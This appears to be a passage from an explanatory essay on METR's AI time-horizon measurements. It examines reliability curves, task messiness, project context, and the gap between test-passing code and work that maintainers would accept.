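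Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts 19 minutes, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But later models fell further below the prediction. METR puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, while a constant hazard predicts 44. Even after METR's adjustments, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 5 or 6, well above the 3.1 that a constant hazard implies.

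In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. Engineers use this curve for the lifetimes of machine parts:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When $k$ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute declines as the task goes on. Every model tested had a $k$ below 1, and most were close to 0.6. A $k$ of 0.6 gives a 50-to-80 ratio of 6.6, much closer to METR's figures. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout the task, but their $k$ hardly changed.

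For the human baseliners $k$ was about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly on long tasks than the agents' does. Ord had already noticed this in METR's chart of human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

One explanation is that people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, but the hazard can also fall when nobody repairs anything. Suppose half of all tasks contain many steps an agent handles badly and the other half contain few. Even if the chance of failure per minute is constant within each half, success in the combined data would fall quickly at first, as the hard tasks fail, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy half. Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would have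 the same effect on the human curve. The curves alone therefore don't show that agents recover from errors during a task, or that people do so better.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

METR's logistic curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two nearly agree between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies, but diverge quickly above 80%. The table applies each curve to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

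| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve ($\beta$ = 0.87) | Weibull ($k$ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 h | 5.4 h | 4.1 h |
| 90% | 4.1 h | 2.1 h | 1.2 h |
| 99% | 23 min | 8 min | 1.4 min |

At 99% reliability, the longest horizon estimate is about 17 times the shortest. With these typical slopes, the Weibull horizon is about a sixth of METR's, and Ord puts it as low as a twentieth. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". On these curves, 99% reliability lags 50% reliability by 22 to 37 months at the current doubling time.

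Measuring a failure rate as low as 1% would take more tasks, not just more runs on the existing ones. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but its entire suite has only 228, ranging from one second to 30 hours. It would need that many because an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail only about three tasks in 300. Even if an agent passed all 300, METR could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 1%. The tasks would need to be varied because similar ones might all lack the feature that makes the agent fail in real use.

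The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2% of them have a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, no agent can score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Finally, the relevant tasks would be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to estimate even a 95% horizon confidently.

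METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar. That is reasonable, but the similarity is weak evidence about the 99% horizon, since both trends come from the same fitted curves. Agents may also have a minimum failure rate that doesn't depend on task length. If they fail one trivial task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, they have no 99.9% horizon, however capable they become. METR tried a version of its curve with a minimum failure rate, based on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks, and that version predicted results about as well as the standard one.

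### What a second attempt is worth

The obvious way to improve on a 50% success rate is to try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, and in five attempts 97% of the time. Three attempts would therefore be enough to exceed 80%.

Repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Retrying can help only with tasks where results vary, and GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If it has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, and no number of attempts raises it above 67%.

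Other systems show the same pattern. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs agreed 83% of the time, so another attempt might change the outcome for about one pairing of system and task in six. That average includes many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for the system, so retries help more on tasks near its horizon. When an agent fails a task every time, it is usually because the task requires something it can't do, such as fixing a bug it doesn't understand.

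The ceiling of 67% is somewhat too low, because "always failed" means only that the agent failed all of METR's runs, typically six to eight. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at a task will fail six times in a row about half the time. Dozens of attempts would solve some of these tasks, but someone would then have to find the one good result among dozens of bad ones, which is practical only if checking takes almost no effort.

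### When half is enough

How much time an unreliable agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job would take a person time $T$, checking the agent's version takes time $c$, and the person does the job themselves whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected human time is $c + (1-p)T$, which is less than $T$ whenever $c < pT$. At a 50% success rate, handing the job over saves time as long as checking takes less than half as long as doing the work.

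For a two-hour job with a ten-minute check, the expected time falls from 120 minutes to 70 at 50% success, and to 34 at 80%. Speeding up a program is a good example of work that is quick to check, because a timer and a set of tests show whether the agent has succeeded. A low success rate also does little harm when a failed attempt changes nothing and costs little to run.

This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If a reviewer misses one failure in ten and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, about one approved result in 11 is wrong. At an 80% success rate it is about one in 40, and at 98% about one in 500. Where nobody can check the work without repeating most of it, whoever relies on the result faces the agent's full failure rate. METR concludes that tasks that are hard to verify and where reliability is critical need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth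 automating. A 50% horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task.

Epoch AI thinks real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic case, but says the right threshold in general isn't clear. Using a simple extrapolation of METR's curve, it found that a model with a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%.

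METR notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work agents can take over. An agent might need help half as often, but when it fails, it will probably do so further into a more complicated job, and a person will need longer to fix the problem.

Holding agents to 80% or 99% reliability may seem unfair, because people aren't fully reliable either. METR's human baseliners succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, therefore defines the horizon as the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than the baseliners. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If the trend continued, agents would match human reliability on tasks of every length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

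The comparison makes the agents look better than they should, because many of the human failures had little to do with ability. Epoch AI lists missing expertise, boredom and interruptions among the causes, and says that METR's pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to better-paid tasks. A professional with a client and a reputation to protect would presumably do better. The result is also fragile because the new horizon is the point where the human and AI curves cross, and when two curves have nearly the same slope, a small change in either moves that point a long way.

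An agent doesn't have to be reliable to score well on the Remote Labor Index. The automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is acceptable, so an agent that succeeded half the time would score 50%, even if clients couldn't trust it with the next job. The need for reliability delays the point at which clients can use agents without close checking, but it can't explain why Opus 4.6 scored only 4%.

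## How much messier tasks lower success

Real projects are also messier than METR's tasks. A client may leave out half of what they want, the situation may change during the work, and some mistakes are permanent. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by counting how many of 16 messiness features each task has.

| Feature | A task has this feature if... |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it |
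| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting point |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weaker professional would quite likely do permanent damage in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | things that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing |
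| Unclear cause and effect | it is hard to tell whether the agent or something else caused a result |
| Scoring not fully automatic | a person has to do some of the scoring |
| Implied requirements | a product could meet every stated requirement and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated scoring rules | the agent doesn't know exactly what counts, and this makes it unclear what to do |
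| Opponent | another agent or program exploits any weakness |
| No means of checking | the agent can't easily test its answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to work with others, or run several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
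| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

METR illustrates implied requirements with a task to train a good small language model. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment might meet every written target but still be too slow to use.

Two contractors and a researcher at METR rated the roughly 100 tasks that take people a minute or more. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. It gives no score for more ordinary jobs, but few would come near 16, since they rarely have features such as requiring the agent to permanently improve itself.

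### The size of the penalty

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so METR compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain ($R^2 = 0.25$).

On a typical success curve, an agent with a 50% chance of success loses about 15 percentage points when the task becomes twice as long. One more messy feature therefore lowers success about as much as half a doubling in task length. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents make up that loss in about two months. If the same penalty held beyond the range METR tested, the 50% horizon on work with 9 messy features would be about a ninth of the horizon on the suite's average task, a delay of 11 months. With 15 features, it would be about an eightieth, and the delay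 would be almost two years.

These figures are rough, and METR's method could bias them in either direction. METR averaged over strong and weak models. The success rate of a model that already fails almost every task can't fall much further when tasks get messier, so the penalty for a model working on tasks near its horizon is probably larger than the average. But METR also chose features that it expected models of the time to struggle with. It warns that this probably makes the penalty look too large, and that adjustments based on the score may work less well for models released much later.

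Some kinds of mess don't hurt agents. In a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research documents, METR gave the folders random numbers and the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned "the AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", and o1 often guessed after searching for the exact phrase and finding nothing. Without the name, it searched more widely.

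*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later analysis on LessWrong, used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are much better at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but also concludes that simple, measurable properties of tasks may not describe the pattern well. The messiness score is also a crude measure, because it counts 16 features and weights them equally.

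METR's transcripts give a better idea of which features cause trouble. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked agents to work out a hidden mathematical function that they couldn't test freely. Agents without an easy way to check their work often couldn't tell whether it was right. Agents also tended not to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file explaining how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error.

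Newer models still have some of these problems. In its June evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

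### Why growth matters more than the penalty

Like a fixed error in METR's human times, a fixed penalty for messiness delays the date at which agents reach any given horizon by the same amount. If messiness also slows the growth of the horizon, the delay keeps increasing. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

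The next table applies the same reasoning to current figures. It assumes a 27-hour horizon on clean tasks and, purely as an example, a horizon one tenth as long on messy ones.

| Horizon to reach | Clean tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | Messy tasks, same doubling time | Messy tasks, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 167 hours | 9 months | 21 months | 43 months |

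If agents' time horizon on messy tasks grows as fast as their horizon on less messy tasks, it stays 12 months behind. In the slower-growth scenario, the lag is 26 months at a 40-hour horizon and 33 months at a 167-hour horizon.

METR's evidence suggests that agents are improving as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. METR split its tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and tracked success rates on both from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in each half, and METR saw no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

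Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique of METR's graph in Transformer, emphasises that no model in METR's results exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its headline result because those tasks are the most realistic. The messier tasks are also longer on average, which explains some of the low score. A low score is compatible with fast growth, so it doesn't contradict METR's claim about the trend.

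The evidence for equal growth is weak. Each half contains only about 50 tasks, and very few of the short ones are messy. The suite's average messiness score is only 3.2, so the comparison can't show how fast agents are improving at work with 10 or 12 of the features.

Equal percentage-point gains in success also don't necessarily mean equal growth in the horizon. Suppose success rose from 55% to 95% on clean tasks and from 20% to 60% on messy ones. Both gains are 40 points, but if the two success curves had the same slope, the messy horizon would have doubled only about two thirds as many times as the clean one. If success had instead risen from 40% to 80% on clean tasks and from 5% to 45% on messy ones, the messy horizon would have doubled about one and a half times as many times as the clean one.

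Tasks under an hour are also a poor test for a difference, because many of them fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length. A modest improvement in a model can raise its success on most of these tasks at once, so large gains on them are weak evidence of progress on messy work that takes days.

METR doesn't rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the tasks agents would need to master to automate software engineers' jobs. Naam argues that it already is, because horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. It is reasonable to assume that horizons grow equally fast on tasks slightly messier than METR's average, but for most realistic projects that assumption is a guess.

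### What it is worth to know the project

Even a tidy task can be hard for someone who doesn't know its background. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean the background information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the instructions and unknown to most outside experts. A programmer who maintains a piece of software may remember a similar fault from last year and know where to look and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

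METR designed most of its tasks to need little context, but it also tested models on its own code without this restriction. It turned five real requests for changes into six tasks by splitting one in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. All three models failed almost every time on four of the six tasks.

METR had outside contractors attempt four of the six.

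| Change | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that fails when saving a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct a statistical resampling method | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| One part of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The contractor's version of the resampling change still needed corrections before METR could use it, so the true gap there is larger.

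If these ratios held for longer jobs, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of succeeding at work that takes a maintainer only 27 to 96 minutes. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report would correspond to 1.5 to 5.5 hours of a maintainer's time.

However, the last column fits equally well with the idea that getting to know a project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. The contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes on every job, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. If the extra time stays about the same on longer jobs, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would still take a maintainer about six and a half.

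A second small check by METR supports the idea that being new to a project adds a fixed amount of time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR timed its contractors on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. They took 33 minutes on average, about eight times the 4 minutes that METR uses as the typical value for that group. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took a little over two hours, close to the estimate. Unfamiliarity with the code therefore seems to slow people proportionally less on longer jobs, although six problems is a small sample. The added time probably still grows somewhat with the size of the job, since a large job usually involves more unfamiliar parts of a project than a small one.

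The two explanations lead to similar estimates for work that has to be fairly reliable. With a typical success curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes in contractor time. A maintainer would need 5 to 19 minutes for the same work if the ratios hold, or 3 to 32 minutes if the extra time is fixed.

Delegating jobs that small saves little time. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt. If checking a five-minute fix took that long, delegating it would save time only if the agent succeeded on more than 70% of attempts. An agent that is very useful to someone who has just joined a project can therefore be nearly useless to the colleague who built it.

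Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and some had to look up basic statistical methods. The models knew both but had trouble with the wider context of the code. In about 30 attempts, no model managed to add simple comments to ten files. An agent that succeeds about as often as a contractor may still not improve over a few weeks on the project, as a contractor does.

Context could affect how fast horizons grow as well as how long they are. Witkin argues that proper experts would shorten METR's long tasks much more than its short ones, so the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR reports. But in METR's timings, familiarity with a project saved proportionally more time on short jobs. In a sample of recordings, METR also found that on many 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.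 If short tasks have the most inflated times, METR has overestimated early models' horizons and underestimated growth. On SWE-bench Verified, where the time estimates assume some familiarity, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Witkin could still be right about expertise in a subject, which these checks don't test.

METR suggests that agents may eventually acquire context on their own. It chose a month as a milestone partly because new employees often start being productive after about that long. An agent that could do a month-long task could in principle spend part of that time learning how the project works.

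### Working with other people

No task in METR's 2025 suite requires an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. Kwa and colleagues expect such tasks to be harder, because the agent would have to predict what others will do and coordinate with them as the work goes on. They haven't measured how much harder, and the messiness penalty doesn't include this effect because the suite has no such tasks to estimate it from.

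Collaboration could also make some jobs easier. A person who gets a vague request can ask the client what they meant, and a manager who sees an early draft can correct a misunderstanding before it wastes a week of work. METR's agents get one set of instructions and can't ask anyone to clarify them.

This makes very long horizons hard to interpret. None of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person, so METR concludes in its January note that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently.

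### When attempts are expensive

An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying many things, but only while attempts are cheap and mistakes do little harm. Both are usually true in METR's suite. Few tasks limit an important resource, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would be more expensive. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR would have had to pay a software engineer for the same work.

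METR has since developed a measure called the expenditure horizon for work where money matters. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it compares how much improvement people and agents achieve for a given budget, counting other costs of the work as well as the cost of running the AI. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equally good value, with agents the better choice below it and people above it. In METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder.

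Human working time doesn't capture how much each attempt at a task costs. Designing an experiment might take a researcher two hours whether it costs $10 or $10,000 to run. An agent could do well on the $10 experiment by running it fifty times with different settings, and still be a poor choice for the $10,000 one.

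## When no program can score the work

Agents also have an advantage on METR's original tasks because a program checks whether they have succeeded, which is true of few paid jobs. Automatic scoring lets METR test a new model on hundreds of tasks without grading the results by hand, but it also makes agents look better than they would to a client or a colleague.

This is partly because a scoring program covers only some of what people want from the work. In software, the program is usually a set of tests that run the new code on various inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Code that passes can still lack documentation, ignore the project's conventions, or be too tangled for anyone to change safely. It may also come without tests of its own, so the next person to edit it won't notice if they break it.

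AI developers can also train agents on any task that a program can score. Reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of scores, which is practical when a program produces them in seconds but not when an expert has to read each attempt. Agents may therefore have improved most at the kind of task that METR finds easiest to measure.

METR's messiness score can't isolate the effect of scoring that isn't fully automatic, because that is only one of the 16 features it combines. Scoring the same work twice, once with tests and once with a human reviewer, is a better way to measure the effect.

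### An agent on real open-source work in 2025

METR (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already made these changes, which took them between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model is now almost two years old, so its scores are out of date, but the study is still a good guide to the kinds of fault that tests miss.

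The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of runs. A typical success curve for a model with a one-hour horizon predicts about 44% on tasks of this length, so the coding itself was about as hard as METR's usual tasks. METR's staff then read 15 of the solutions and found that none could be merged into the project's official code without substantial extra work.

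The table lists the faults they found. Its last column is not from METR's study, but reflects what ordinary programming tools can do.

| Fault | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't do its main job | 100% | 1 of 4 | usually |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 | partly |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 | only whether it exists |
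| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 3 of 4 | yes |
| Code that is wordy, fragile or hard to read | 64% | 2 of 4 | rarely |

Every solution had at least three of the five faults. Apart from code that didn't do its main job, the faults were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. This is weak evidence because only four solutions passed, but it suggests that you can't infer much about the rest of the work from whether a solution passes the tests.

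Holistic judging is harsh because the agent has to get everything right. If an agent had a 50% chance of meeting each of five requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all five in 3% of attempts. With a 70% chance on each, it would meet all five in 17% of attempts, and with a 90% chance, in 59%. A holistic score can therefore stay near zero while an agent steadily improves at every part of the job, and then rise quickly.

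None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but the true success rate could still have been above zero. An agent with an 18% chance of producing mergeable work would fail 15 times in a row about 5% of the time. On a typical success curve, an 18% success rate on these jobs implies a 50% horizon of about 14 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for code that only has to pass the tests. Judging the work as a whole therefore probably shortened the horizon by a factor of at least three, which agents would make up in about six months at the current doubling time. If the true rate was 5%, the factor would be about 17 and catching up would take about 15 months.

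The study probably overstates the problem for software in general. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules on documentation and formatting, while many smaller projects don't. METR also used a basic scaffold and spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions.

### Maintainers review solutions that passed the tests

A larger study fixed some of these weaknesses by asking maintainers to judge the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 problems, and 265 of those solutions had passed the tests. The solutions came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR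 didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. On a typical success curve, making a task three times as long lowers the success rate from 62% to 38%, so this gap also equals about six months of progress.

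The maintainers rejected some solutions because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke a different part of the software or didn't fix the reported problem. So the tests had missed some ordinary bugs as well as the qualities that tests aren't meant to measure.

METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers not to penalise missing tests. But the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the remaining problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

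The problems were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. A larger change has more places where a fault could make a maintainer reject it, so the gap could be wider on work that takes days.

It is much less clear whether the gap grew over time. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR describes these results as weak evidence that progress is slower under human review.

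Tests can also be too strict and reject good work. In *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that the original SWE-bench had tests so specific that they could fail a correct fix, and vague instructions that allowed several reasonable solutions when the tests accepted only one. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to filter out such cases. In a separate review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI says the problem arises because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

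METR also had the maintainers review 31 solutions, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for that error rate barely changes the scores, so wrongly rejected solutions don't explain METR's result. Automatic scoring could still understate what agents can do on less carefully screened benchmarks.

### FrontierCode

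Several months later, the coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is now the minimum, and that the question is whether models can write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a real open-source project and one problem to solve. Its solution must pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's written criteria, which cover whether the code behaves correctly, doesn't break the rest of the software, has a clean style and follows the project's conventions.

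The first results were low. Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks in June 2026, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Its summary also reports that FrontierCode passes 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The difference between this score and June's 13.4% doesn't measure progress, because the June score came from a different version of the benchmark and covered only the hardest tasks. Converting either score into a horizon would also require knowing how long the tasks take people.

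The best model's score of 49.1% on Cognition's benchmark suggests that agents can learn to produce mergeable code. Cognition chose difficult problems, and in 2025 METR had found no mergeable solutions among 15. But the best model still fails about half of Cognition's problems, even though coding is the field where agents are strongest.

Written criteria may also be easier to satisfy than a person, as happened with the checklists first tried for the Remote Labor Index. They probably work better for code than for design, because programming projects have more explicit conventions. But a solution could meet every criterion and still not be one the maintainer wants.

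### Tasks that call for judgement

Code is fairly easy to judge, because tests can show whether it works. For its November update, METR added tasks that have no comparable tests. One is designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' attempts useful.

Newsroom America also reports a more favourable result from that task. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two results are compatible if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use. On that reading, models have improved from poor to marginal in a year but don't yet save the researchers any work. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

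In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR probably used the same dataset that METR (2026) lists among its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built it for questions that have no answer key and no agreed way to find the answer, such as whether people have free will. They reasoned that people who disagree about the conclusion can often still agree on whether a particular argument is good.

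The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, and gave it an overall rating. A model rates the same critiques without seeing the experts' ratings.

One measure of the model's error compares every pair of critiques of the same position. If a position has $n$ critiques and a human expert gave them overall ratings $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the error is

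$$E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs in the wrong order}} |r_i - r_j|$$

A model that ranks two critiques in the wrong order loses little if the expert thought them almost equally good, and a lot if the expert thought one excellent and the other worthless. The final score is the average of $E$ over all positions.

One example in the dataset is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake because the premise only reports what someone believes, and the experts rated the critique at or near zero. A better critique points out that the second premise introduces the moral claim, since it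 implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. The experts gave it 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness.

These scores are less objective than a test result. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score mainly measures how well it agrees with one person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by picking up on the writing style and ignoring the argument, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the ones written by AI are disproportionately weak.

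Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR already limits some of its claims to verifiable tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly.

### Does training on checkable rewards explain the gap?

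If labs improve models mainly by training them on work that a program can score, agents should be best at that work, and the gap between it and other work should keep growing. The trend in METR's horizon would then be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. This is the sceptics' most serious argument, because it would explain why the gap might never close on its own.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately targeted both fields, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

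However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, even though a program scores that too. It suggests the set-up may be the reason, because models can't use external tools and labs haven't focused on this kind of set-up in recent training. If so, the speed-up depends on which tasks labs choose to train on, and automatic scoring only makes a task easier to choose. But Epoch AI has only one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

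Cooper and colleagues found something similar with philosophical arguments. Letting models reason at length before answering has made them much better at mathematics and programming, but it didn't usually make them better judges of arguments. We would expect this if training on checkable problems teaches a way of thinking that works mainly on such problems. The models they tested are more than a year old, though, and newer ones may reason better about philosophy.

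But the same experiments also showed that models with greater general capabilities judged arguments better. Newer models also do better than those of a year ago on METR's evaluation-design task. In the maintainers' reviews, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. Either some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to work that no program can score, or labs are also training them on that work.

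Standard tools already detect formatting errors and measure how much of the code its tests cover, so programs can check for several of the faults reported in METR's 2025 study, although SWE-bench's tests don't. For qualities that no ordinary program can score, such as readable documentation, labs can use another language model to judge the work and provide the reward. METR wrote in 2025 that if such judges work well on a large scale, the gap between automatic scoring and holistic judging is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

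How far this can go depends on how good the judges are, so the philosophy task is more relevant to ordinary work than it seems. A lab that used Claude Opus 4 to grade arguments would have rewarded the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and trained its next model to write more like it. Models are still worse judges than people on questions with no agreed method. Deciding whether documentation follows a project's written standards is much easier, and model judges are probably closer to good enough there.

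Training on checkable rewards therefore plausibly explains why agents are ahead on work that METR can score, but it doesn't imply that they have stopped improving at other work. In METR's larger study of code, the tasks agents could complete were roughly a third as long when the work was judged for quality as when a program scored it, and there is only weak evidence that this gap was growing. For research judgement, there are too few measurements to say how far behind agents are or how fast they are catching up.

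### How much repair the work needs

A solution that a maintainer would reject can still be useful if it is easy to fix. METR estimated that the solutions in its 2025 study needed 42 minutes of repair on average, and those that passed the tests needed 26. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the work themselves, so a solution that passed the tests left about a third of the job to do. Some repairs might need only a one-sentence instruction to the agent, such as a reminder to write the documentation, although METR notes that a typical solution needed several repairs.

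These estimates are rough and probably too low. METR's staff compared each solution with the finished human version, which made the faults easier to see. A developer with only the agent's version must first find the faults by reading it closely, and the bugs that tests miss are the hardest to find.

The maintainers' reviews also suggest that many rejected solutions were not close to finished. METR repeated its analysis with a lower standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Relative to the human solutions, the models still scored only about half as high as the tests implied.

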